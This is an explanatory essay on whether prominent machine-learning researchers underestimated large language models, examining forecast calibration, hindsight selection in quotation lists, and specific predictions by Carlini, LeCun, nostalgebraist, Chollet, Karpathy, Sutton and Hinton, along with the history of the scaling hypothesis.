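# Have leading machine-learning researchers underestimated large language models, and what would that say about research taste?

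## What exactly is the claim, and what would show it to be true?

Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security and machine-learning researcher, wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that he had been "clearly and obviously wrong" about the future of large language models. For years he had thought of them as fun toys with no practical use.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions, reason and act. The best-known LLM product is OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022. At that time, the leading AI systems could not reliably pass licensing exams in law and medicine or write working software from a simple prompt. By early 2026 they did both, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language,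 helped to invent these models. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in the field and reported that the models' growth took many in it "entirely by surprise".

Some writers draw a much bigger conclusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, says that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Gwern Branwen went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), writing that AI researchers had "no coherent model" of how progress happens and did not learn from failed predictions. Together, remarks like these make a claim with three parts.

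1. Some leading machine-learning researchers were wrong about what language models would do.
2. Leading researchers as a group erred in one direction, by expecting too little.
3. The error reveals a defect in their research taste, meaning their judgement about which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.

One documented case is enough to show that some researchers were wrong, and Carlini has provided his own. Showing that the group leaned one way requires a sample of the group. Showing that their taste was poor requires further evidence, because a whole field can misjudge a technology for lack of data, and a person can run excellent experiments on a technology while misjudging its future. Carlini was studying language models during the years when he thought they were toys, and it is hard to call that a bad choice of subject.

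### What the models do and how people measure it

A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. In pretraining, the first stage of building an LLM, the network receives text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "The capital of France is", it should put a high probability on "Paris". LLMs can have billions of weights and train on trillions of tokens (Binz et al., 2025). Developers track progress by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

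Developers don't program language models to translate or do arithmetic. A model learns any such skills during pretraining because they help it predict the next token. Much of the early doubt was about whether such a simple task could produce broad abilities. The opposing view, the scaling hypothesis, is that simple networks gain these abilities mainly when developers make them larger and train them on more data.

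Old predictions about language models are hard to grade because the models no longer improve through pretraining alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from further training after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use. Suppose someone said in 2020 that predicting the next word would never, by itself, produce a good mathematician. A system that became good at maths by also practising on thousands of problems, with a reward for each right answer, would not refute that claim, though it would refute the broader claim that no system built on a language model would ever be a good mathematician. Carlini (2024) dealt with this problem in the online questionnaire *You should forecast the future of AI* by counting any AI system that works without human input, including a language model with internet access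 or the ability to run code.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath, for example, consists of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days. Benchmarks make forecasts easy to check, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which scores often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. So a researcher who expected language models to be of little use in everyday work could be right for a time, even if they underestimated the models' benchmark scores.

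A capability forecast is a dated, checkable prediction of what AI systems will be able to do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked respondents to predict the highest accuracy that any AI model would reach on FrontierMath by given dates. The median expert's answer for 2030 was 75%. Respondents also gave a low figure, which they thought the result had a one-in-four chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had the same chance of exceeding. Ranges like these can be used to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many ranges and is 90% sure of each, about nine in ten should contain the answer.

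Calibration matters in deciding who was wrong. A researcher who gave an achievement a 10% chance and then saw it happen has not clearly made a mistake, because things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. But if ten achievements that the researcher rated at 10% all happened, the estimates were probably too low.

### Predictions, interpretations and choices

Scepticism about language models takes several forms that are easy to confuse, especially in a list of embarrassing quotations. Three people might all be unimpressed by a model's mathematics. One predicts that no LLM will score above 50% on a certain test by the end of next year. Another says the model gets its answers by matching patterns and does not understand them. The third says nothing about the model and spends a five-year grant on a different approach.

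Only the prediction can be scored directly. In his 2024 questionnaire, Carlini contrasted "AIs can never reason", which nobody can refute, with the claim that an AI will never beat a human at Go, which is testable and false. He also considered the enthusiasts' claim that "AIs will be as smart as PhDs" too vague to test, and would have preferred a claim about passing the doctoral qualifying exam at Berkeley.

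Even a specific prediction is a poor guide if it has no date. Events can only prove an undated "never" wrong, so a count of the "never" statements that have been settled will show nothing but failures, even if most such statements are true. This somewhat weakens Carlini's remark that language-model researchers have a "poor track record" with claims about what the models could never do. His aside that existing models had already refuted several of those claims is stronger evidence, because those researchers were wrong about what models could do at the time. He also distinguishes "can not" from "currently do not". A researcher who reported in 2020 that the models of the day failed at some task may have been correct.

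Interpretations, such as "it doesn't understand", are harder to judge than predictions. Carlini thinks "understand" has no clear definition and makes no difference to usefulness, since nobody asks whether Stockfish, the strongest chess program, understands chess. This seems right about usefulness, but how a model gets its answers is still a real scientific question, and a high score doesn't answer it. Someone who says "it doesn't understand" may be talking about how the model works, in which case the remark shouldn't be counted as a failed forecast. Often, though, the speaker adds that because the model doesn't understand, it will fail on problems unlike those it has seen. That is a prediction and can be tested like any other. Carlini advises sceptics to write down beforehand the least impressive demonstration that would change their minds, and to look at it again in a year or two.

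Researchers' choices of what to fund or work on are only indirect evidence of what they expected. The holder of that five-year grant may have thought language models were a dead end, promising but crowded, too expensive for a university, or less interesting than something else. To score the choice, we would have to know what the same money would have produced elsewhere. This makes the charge against research taste harder to establish, because researchers show their taste mostly through their choices, and the statements that are easiest to score may have little to do with taste.

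Surprise doesn't show that a researcher had made a wrong forecast either, because someone with no expectation can be just as surprised. The researchers who told Quanta Magazine how their field had changed were describing, years later, how the change had felt.

### What "systematic" would require

People can be bad at forecasting without erring mostly in one direction. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, an online essay, argues that both AI researchers and outsiders have historically been very bad at predicting AI progress, and that this is a reason to distrust confident views about what language models will become, including bold ones. If leading researchers *systematically* underestimated the models, most of their wrong predictions must have been too low.

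To test the claim, we should look at the signed error, which shows whether progress was faster or slower than forecast. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts that 421 people made near the start of 2025. They predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach that year on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
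|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |

On the four tests with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by about 10 points on average, ignoring direction. When direction is counted, progress was faster than forecast by an average of between 6 and 7 points, but two benchmarks account for nearly all of that difference. The five rows also aren't independent trials because, as Epoch AI points out, performance on these tests is correlated, so one good year for AI raises all the scores. The direction of a group's errors can also depend on the question. The same forecasters underestimated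 the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, predicting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion, but they expected a good deal more public concern about AI than there was.

Besides signed errors, the group claim needs dated statements and some agreement on what would count as a correct prediction. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. The discussion under *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, includes a grade of "False in the relevant sense" for this forecast and a dispute over what Amodei had meant. Murphy and colleagues set the criteria before anyone answers, but they still had to drop a question about AI in schools because too many people misread it.

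The statements should also be sincere. Gwern Branwen suspected that researchers' public comments on AI risk were meant to keep them respectable, and would have been the same whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. If he was right, old interviews are weak evidence of what researchers believed, and therefore of whether they had poor foresight. Murphy and colleagues worry about a milder version of this problem, in which survey respondents answer with what they would like to happen, so they pay for accuracy to discourage it.

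The requirement that collections of quotations most often fail is that the forecasts not be chosen because they were wrong. Suppose 100 researchers each forecast a model's score on a test. Ten say 5%, ten say 15%, and so on up to ten who say 95%, so the average forecast is 50%. If the model then scores exactly 50%, the average forecast is correct, but anyone looking for doubters can still quote ten experts who said 5%.

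If the model scores 30% instead, the group has expected too much, by 20 points on average, but the same ten people still look foolish. If it scores 70%, the group has expected too little. The page of quotations would be identical in every case, so a reader who had only that page could not tell which result had occurred. This is hindsight selection, which means choosing whom to quote after the result is known.

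Judging forecasters by a single result can also make them look better than they are. Had the model scored 95%, the ten forecasters at the top of the range would look like visionaries. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, showed with a formal model that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability, and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in professionals' forecasts. People who habitually make extreme predictions catch more of the extreme outcomes but miss more of the ordinary ones. One spectacular hit is therefore weak evidence about a person's judgement, and the same caution should apply to one spectacular miss.

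### Who counts as a top researcher

A top, or leading, researcher is someone whose work in machine learning had already won unusual recognition when they made the statement, as shown by very high citation counts, major awards or the direction of an important laboratory. The definition has to rest on the person's standing before the result was known. Otherwise people could be counted as top researchers because they guessed right, or excluded because they guessed wrong, and the definition would determine the answer. The line is blurry, but Carlini, with three best-paper awards from ICML, one of the field's main conferences, and three more from security conferences, is a reasonable fit.

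Most of the numerical evidence comes from a wider group than leading researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had recently published at any of six top-tier venues, so a doctoral student with a single paper could qualify. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS. Those who replied had a lower h-index, a measure of output and citations, than those who did not, so eminent researchers made up a smaller share of respondents than of those invited. The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis were even less like leading researchers. Most had some experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less.

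Murphy and colleagues deliberately recruited prominent people. Of their 339 experts, 76 are computer scientists, and ten of those (about 3% of the panel) are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI. Most of the other experts were chosen for their knowledge of AI's industry, economics or policy. A separate group consists of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on general questions. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts invited but 8% of those who answered. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for gaps like this, their main results barely changed, but they did not weight by citation count.

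Surveys and tournaments have dates, numbers and a known sample, but they include few leading researchers. The evidence about those researchers therefore comes mostly from quotations, which someone selected and which may not be representative.

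## What did prominent researchers say language models would not do, and what happened?

In about 2021, when other people were starting to think that language models might be important, Nicholas Carlini expected a system that learns by predicting the next token to become incoherent after a few paragraphs. He was also fairly certain that such a system would never form an internal model of the world, and would therefore remain a simple statistical predictor.

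He kept his low opinion through OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020), and even Google's PaLM (2022), which had 540 billion weights and could explain jokes. Carlini recalls finding the jokes cute but wanting someone to tell him when the model could do something useful.

The claim about coherent text was wrong. By March 2025, Carlini was describing models that solved mathematics problems like an early doctoral student and wrote code like an expert competitive programmer. The claim about world models is harder to test, because researchers disagree about how much a system must represent before it counts as having one. Kenneth Li and colleagues produced a clear small example in 2022. They trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When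 they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match. This suggests that next-token prediction can produce a world model, at least of an Othello board.

Carlini still believes that something fundamental will stop language models from improving exponentially, but he has "no earthly idea" what. He no longer trusts the usual explanations, such as the claim that a model can't become better than its training data. Researchers have trained models on the chess games of weak players, and the models played better than anyone did in those games. He thought the barrier most likely to last was that language models can't produce new knowledge, although he found it hard to define "new" exactly. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, so that barrier no longer holds in mathematics. Carlini published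 this a week before joining Anthropic, which he disclosed. The job gives him an interest in promoting today's models, but little reason to invent past mistakes of his own.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, has cited PaLM's jokes as one of the things that changed his mind. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Days later he put it at 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He had assumed that artificial networks would improve as they became more like brains, but came to suspect that they already had an advantage over brains, because copies of a digital model can share what each one learns.

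Hinton's old view was an estimate of timing, and no model has yet proved it wrong. He abandoned it because of what he saw. That makes him a good witness to surprise among leading researchers, but a poor example of a failed forecast. (His best-known failed forecast, about radiologists, erred in the opposite direction.)

### The object on the table

The most quoted example comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He gave it in January 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, on the *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this. A machine that learned only from text would therefore never know it, however powerful it became, and that included even a hypothetical "GPT 5000". His reason was that text holds a tiny amount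 of information about the world compared with what an intelligent system needs.

LeCun did think machines could learn by prediction, and he wanted them to learn by predicting video. In the same interview he called filling in missing information the best shot anyone had at intelligence, and he thought it quite possible that intelligence is "just statistics". Years later, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said he had been surprised that simple prediction works so well for text, after spending at least ten years trying to make it work for video.

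The prediction about the table was unusually easy to check, and it soon proved wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answered this kind of question easily. GPT-4 also accepts images, which makes it a slightly weaker test of what a model can learn from text alone, but the text-only model behind the first ChatGPT could usually answer too. The models can also say what happens to a cup on a tray or a suitcase on a trolley, and having read a transcript of the interview wouldn't explain that.

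LeCun's mistake was to think that a fact must be stated in text before a model can learn it from text. Perhaps nobody had ever written down that objects move with tables, but people often write about spilled drinks, overloaded trolleys and plates sliding off trays, and knowing how objects behave helps a model predict such sentences.

LeCun's later case against LLMs is broader and much harder to refute. In the March 2024 interview in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he defended his view that LLMs that generate one token at a time are not the route to superhuman intelligence. In a May 2025 interview excerpted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI, and he has advised researchers not to work on them. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a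 company that builds "world models", which predict the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action.

In October 2026, LeCun acknowledged that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but said that robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training, according to *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026). On the same day, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026) reported him as saying that current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, with two large exceptions, mathematics and software development. LeCun explains these exceptions by the fact that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can try many answers and learn from the ones that work. This seems right, and it means that success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success at household tasks.

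Some of his other arguments are weaker. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he pointed out that a person would need about 400,000 years to read the text that the largest models train on, and that a small child has already taken in about as much raw information through the eyes. But most of what a child sees in one second is almost identical to what they saw the second before, whereas text is already a summary of what people thought worth recording. Comparing raw quantities doesn't show which source contains more of what a machine needs, and relying on quantity is roughly what went wrong in 2022. Robots' poor housework isn't clean evidence about LLMs either, because robots also have trouble with their hands and sensors.

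*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) describes newer evidence from a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero released in October 2026. They claim that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times larger. If they are right, LLMs are an inefficient way to learn about the physical world. That would be a good reason to fund AMI, but it wouldn't support the claim that a language model can never learn what happens when someone pushes a table.

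LeCun had argued the other side in 2019. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus posted examples of GPT-2's blunders, LeCun replied that they only showed the model failing at mathematics it hadn't been trained to do. Marcus writes in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that the real problem was the lack of "robust world models" of how events unfold, and that he stands by this completely. Later models no longer make many of those blunders. Marcus's general claim is hard to judge because he can always say that a model's picture of the world isn't robust enough, and in some respects he'll be right.

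In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender made a more philosophical claim with Alexander Koller. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two people on separate islands. The octopus has never seen the things the islanders write about, so Bender and Koller argued that it can't learn what the words mean. When one islander meets an angry bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus has no useful reply. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the example is no longer convincing, but the argument about meaning doesn't depend on it. Neither Bender nor Marcus built their reputation in machine learning, so their mistakes shouldn't count against researchers who did.

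### A careful argument that bigger models would disappoint

The blogger nostalgebraist, who expressed doubts in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), had looked at language models more closely than almost anyone. Nostalgebraist ran a Tumblr bot on successively larger models and had read tens of thousands of samples of their writing.

The post, mostly from July 2021, set out the enthusiasts' case in four steps:

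1. More data and computing power will go on lowering the loss, with no need for new ideas.
2. The loss might fall until only the true randomness of text remains.
3. A model that good would have most human abilities, since to predict a mathematics textbook or a debate between economists perfectly, it would have to be able to write one.
4. The models will get noticeably smarter within an affordable increase in scale.

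Nostalgebraist accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. Companies will pay for ten times more computing power if it produces a meaningful gain in intelligence, but the first three steps don't matter if that gain takes 10^100 times more.

Enthusiasts replied that GPT-3 was already much smarter than GPT-2. Nostalgebraist doubted that anyone had shown this. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 by putting solved examples of a task into the prompt. On most tasks, it did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller whose weights researchers had adjusted for the task. Either GPT-3 was far better than the tests could measure, or the extra size had helped very little.

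A larger model may also do better on a prompted test either because it has more skill at the task or because it is better at inferring what the tester wants. Another pseudonymous blogger, janus, had found that GPT-3's worst failures at translating French came when it didn't attempt a translation. The solved examples in the prompt helped mainly by making the request clear. This is a good criticism of the tests, whatever later models did.

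The predictions that nostalgebraist built on it did much worse. Nostalgebraist wrote that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal", would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and would remain weak at abstract reasoning, from which "little will come". The post illustrated this with GPT-3's garbled synopsis of a Harry Potter film, in which Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in the hospital wing. Nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would still make this sort of mistake, though a little less often.

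The prediction that a model will sometimes contradict itself surely came true in the literal sense, but it was very safe because it gave no rate. The prediction about abstract reasoning was more substantial, and it was wrong. When Carlini drafted his list of barriers in 2025, he could already point to models that worked through hard problems over thousands of tokens, and the theorem-proving that LeCun now takes for granted is clearly abstract reasoning.

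Before publishing the post in November 2021, nostalgebraist added a note saying that it no longer fully reflected their views. The post argued that abilities improve gradually as models grow and almost never appear suddenly at a certain size. Another note concerned BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Its organisers had presented four example tasks, and performance on two of them jumped suddenly at around 100 billion weights.

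In the Alignment Forum comments on nostalgebraist's post, janus offered a simple reason to expect such jumps. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one bad step ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*<sup>100</sup>.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

If a model's success rate at each step rises from 90% to 99.9%, a reader who compares short samples will barely notice the gain of about ten points. But the model will now usually finish a job that it practically never finished before. Real tasks are more forgiving, since a system can sometimes notice and fix a mistake, but the calculation shows how someone could read an enormous number of samples and still fail to predict what came next. Nostalgebraist replied that they hadn't thought of the argument before.

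In the same reply, Nostalgebraist gave a second reason for doubt. They compared their own thinking to a game between a "babbler", which produces plausible arguments, and a "critic", which rejects most of them. A language model seemed to be only a babbler. It could detect a bad argument only after writing it, when the argument was already part of the text it was continuing. Nostalgebraist expected that the critic would have to come from a larger system around the language model.

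### When is a language model no longer a language model?

François Chollet, then at Google and the creator of a widely used neural-network library, had designed a test that would expose a machine with no critic. He introduced the test, called ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers helps little.

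On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, Chollet described LLMs as a "big interpolative memory", meaning they blend stored patterns. He was helping to launch a million-dollar prize for solving ARC. The commentary *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* notes that the host was pleased to meet a sceptic who would state a specific limit on what LLMs could do and not change it later.

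For a while the results strongly supported Chollet. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public practice puzzles, and running it was very expensive, but the test puzzles were new to it. Chollet called the result a surprising and important jump, and he has since released harder versions of the test.

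Whether he was wrong depends on whether o3 is a large language model. OpenAI had trained it further with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for good results. In Carlini's simple account, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a similar system, R1, by giving an ordinary language model hard problems and training it to do more of whatever had led to correct answers. Models trained this way learn to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

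Nat McAleese, then a researcher at OpenAI, described o3's predecessor as "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning. Chollet thought o3 was probably searching through possible chains of reasoning. That would make it different from an LLM alone and closer to the approach he prefers, which combines neural networks with automatic program-writing, as *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* explains. On this reading, o3 succeeded because OpenAI had stopped relying on the method he criticised.

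LeCun draws the boundary in a similar place. In his conversation with Manyika he said that a "pure LLM" does no search, and that a system is no longer pure once it generates many candidate answers and uses a second network to choose the best. But later in the conversation he applied the term LLM to systems that generate and rate many answers, and said they use "a very primitive form" of search. R1 needs no second network to answer a question. It is a single network that produces one token at a time, as GPT-3 did. If it tries an idea, finds a flaw and starts again, it does so in the text it is writing. The same network therefore seems to act as both nostalgebraist's babbler and critic.

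People can define "LLM" however they like, but they shouldn't change the definition after seeing the result. A fairer way to judge an old claim is to check whether the new system works around the limitation its author cited or shows that the author was wrong about it.

- LeCun's reason in 2022 was that text contains too little information about the physical world. Practice at mathematics doesn't add any, so a reasoning model that knows about tables counts against him.
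- Some sceptics reasoned that a model does a fixed amount of computation and so can't solve problems with many steps. As Carlini points out, the amount is fixed for each token, and a model can write as many tokens as it needs. The reason was a bad one even for older models, which often did better when users asked them to think step by step.
- Others reasoned that a system which only imitates text can't do better than imitation. Reinforcement learning gives the model something besides imitation to learn from, so a success by o3 doesn't refute them.

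Chollet's argument is mostly of this last kind. His claim that LLMs would not solve ARC just by training on more text was well supported when he made it, and o3 did not refute it. Readers who took him to mean that the companies building LLMs were far from solving ARC were proved wrong six months later.

Surveys have the same difficulty. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI experts for a report in March 2025, and 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* takes this as evidence that most experts share his opinion. But reasoning models had been on the market for about half a year when the report came out, so some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning as a current approach while others were thinking of GPT-4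 with more data.

### Agents, experience and the objections that remain

By late 2025 few people doubted that LLMs could answer hard questions, and the argument had moved to whether they could do a job. Some people in the industry had called 2025 the year of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on AI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that this would instead be the decade of agents. He said current agents couldn't replace an employee or an intern because they were not intelligent enough, used computers badly and forgot what people told them. He thought fixing these problems would take about ten years. When some people took the interview as gloomy, he replied that his timeline was pessimistic only compared with what people said at AI parties in San Francisco.

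Part of it looked out of date within months. In January 2026 Karpathy wrote that he had gone from doing most of his programming by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. In February he wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December and have worked since.

Karpathy's description of the agents should not count as an error, because he was reporting what the tools could do in October and later said he had been right. His ten-year estimate hasn't failed either, because it was for an agent that could do everything a good employee does, and programming is only one kind of work. But someone who used "about a decade" to predict when agents would change programming would have been badly misled, and Karpathy himself seems to have been surprised by what happened in December.

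Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, made a more fundamental objection. He told Patel in September 2025 that LLMs were a dead end because they learn what a person would say, when an intelligent agent should learn what will happen. He argued that they have no goal in the world, so they can't judge from what happens whether they acted well, and that they don't learn from experience as they work. He expected systems that do to overtake them. This surprised some enthusiasts for large models, who often cite his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argued that general methods that exploit more computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge.

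When Patel mentioned success in mathematics, Sutton answered that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. LeCun now makes nearly the same distinction. Sutton gave no date or test, so nobody can yet say whether he is right. It is also unclear what evidence would settle the question. If a company teaches an LLM to learn continually from its own experience, Sutton could attribute the result mainly to experience, while the company could say that the LLM made it possible.

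The sceptics have several strong points about present systems. An LLM's weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. It can keep notes or reread a long conversation, but it doesn't become more skilled over a month in a job, as a new employee would. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

LLMs also need far more data than people do. In his 2025 essay, Carlini agrees that the difference is many orders of magnitude, but he doesn't think it will prevent progress for the next few years, because companies have not yet run out of data. A sceptic who is right about this weakness may still be wrong about how soon it will matter. o3 made the objection a little less clear-cut by learning the rule for each ARC task from a few examples, but only after training on more text than anyone could read.

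Reliability is the remaining weakness. LeCun told Manyika that developers have experts write good answers to common questions, but the supply of uncommon questions is infinite. A system can therefore seem brilliant until somebody words a question in an unfamiliar way, and then look "totally stupid". Chollet has likewise attributed some of the models' apparent progress to brittle fixes by human annotators, which take a lot of labour. Automatic checking has removed much of that labour in mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers. The objection still applies to much ordinary work, which has no answer key. It also matters more as tasks get longer, because errors accumulate, as in janus's calculation. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step will usually fail somewhere in a hundred steps unless it can catch its own mistakes.

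### Sorting the claims

| Verdict | Who and when | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Carlini, about 2021 | Next-token prediction won't give coherent text beyond a few paragraphs |
| Wrong | LeCun, 2022 | No machine that learns only from text will know that an object moves with its table |
| Wrong | nostalgebraist, 2021 | Larger models won't be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not |
| Right | Chollet, 2024 | LLMs won't solve ARC just by storing more patterns from text |
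| Right | Karpathy, 2025 | The agents of October 2025 could not do an employee's job |
| Unresolved | Karpathy, 2025 | Agents that can do such a job are about ten years away |
| Unresolved | LeCun, 2025 | Just scaling up LLMs won't produce human-level AI |
| Unresolved | Sutton, 2025 | LLMs are a dead end, and systems that learn from experience will overtake them |
| Unresolved (withdrawn) | Hinton, before 2023 | AI smarter than people is at least 30 to 50 years away |
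| Not checkable | Marcus, since 2019 | LLMs lack robust world models |
| Not checkable | Bender and Koller, 2020 | A system that learns only from the form of language can't learn meaning |

Three of the five settled claims are wrong, but this doesn't mean that researchers were wrong 60% of the time, because the count depends on how finely one divides their statements into claims. Carlini's remark about world models and each of LeCun's objections from 2026 could have separate rows. Also, one of the claims marked right describes the tools available at the time, and a description of the present is much easier to get right than a forecast.

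Some of these claims are also easier to test than others. Carlini and LeCun named small, specific abilities that they said models would lack, and models acquired them within a few years. LeCun's claim about human-level AI is a "never" with no end date, so it can be disproved but not confirmed.

The worst problem is hindsight selection. Of the six prominent machine-learning researchers in the table, only Carlini and LeCun made a definite prediction that has clearly failed, and both are in the table because their predictions failed.

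## Who expected scale to work, and how much did they foresee?

While Carlini thought of language models as toys, a small group at OpenAI was spending millions of dollars to make them bigger, a bet based on an idea older than the models.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an early version of the case for scale in 1998. He estimated from computer-vision programs that matching the human retina would take about a billion calculations a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion. As Gwern Branwen recounts in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Moravec thought AI had "marked time" for 30 of its first 50 years because of limited hardware. He expected supercomputers to be fast enough long before cheap machines were, but he thought their owners would reserve them for work like physics simulations, so AI would have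 to wait for fast machines that cost about $1,000. He expected these to match a lizard or mouse in the 2010s and a person in the 2020s. He also expected engineers to be the last to admit that their machines had minds.

Moravec's dates now look impressive. In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that led much of the field to take neural networks seriously, on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. GPT-3 followed in 2020, but it fits his dates better than his reasoning. Training it cost about $5 million by the estimate that Branwen cites, so somebody had to be willing to pay thousands of times Moravec's price. His argument was also about hardware, and nothing in it suggested that predicting text would be a good use of that hardware.

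Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also thought that growth in computing power would determine when human-level AI arrived, and in 2011 he gave it an even chance of arriving by 2028. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, and Dario Amodei, who had seen speech recognition improve with bigger networks and more recordings, both joined OpenAI, where they could test the idea on language. Sutskever has said that the field already had the right methods but lacked data, computing power and the "conviction" that combining them would work.

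OpenAI raised its stake in stages:

- GPT-1 (2018) had 117 million weights. Researchers usually had to train it further for each task.
- GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion weights. It wrote fluent passages and could attempt tasks such as summarising without further training.
- In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported on language models of many sizes. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the network, the data or the computing power. A formula fitted to results like these is called a scaling law.
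- GPT-3 (May 2020) had 175 billion weights, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

Each stage gave OpenAI some evidence about whether the next would be worth the money. By the time it trained GPT-3, it was relying much less on faith than anyone who had believed Moravec in 1998.

### Why predicting text might teach a machine to reason

Branwen's essay explains why such a simple task might produce broad abilities. Suppose a model reads text one character at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next character. If it gave the correct one a probability of one half, its error is one bit. If it gave a quarter, the error is two bits, and if it has no idea which of 256 characters is coming, the error is eight bits. Training lowers the average. Branwen describes what a model has to learn at each stage:

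1. It learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that spaces come every few letters. This alone takes the error from 8 bits per character to about 5.
2. It learns which words exist and how punctuation and plurals work, which brings the error down to 3 or 4 bits.
3. It learns which words appear together. "Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely. The error is now somewhat below 3 bits.
4. It learns how word order affects meaning, so that "Jefferson was President after Washington" becomes more likely than the reverse. At about 2 bits, its own sentences begin to make sense.
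5. It learns to keep pronouns, styles and storylines consistent. Between 1 and 2 bits, its writing sounds human for a few sentences.

People do better still, at around 0.7 bits per character. Most of what the model has left to learn is what we would call knowledge and reasoning, for example that ice cream in a freezer stays frozen, or that a character who died ten sentences ago shouldn't be speaking.

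These last lessons barely change the average loss. For example, one 73-character sentence describes a woman called Janelle eating ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that doesn't connect names with gender might give "he" and "she" equal chances, which adds one bit to its loss on the sentence, or about 0.014 bits per character. Reasoning errors are much rarer than pronouns, so correcting them improves the average even less. Someone watching only the loss could therefore miss a large change in what a model can do.

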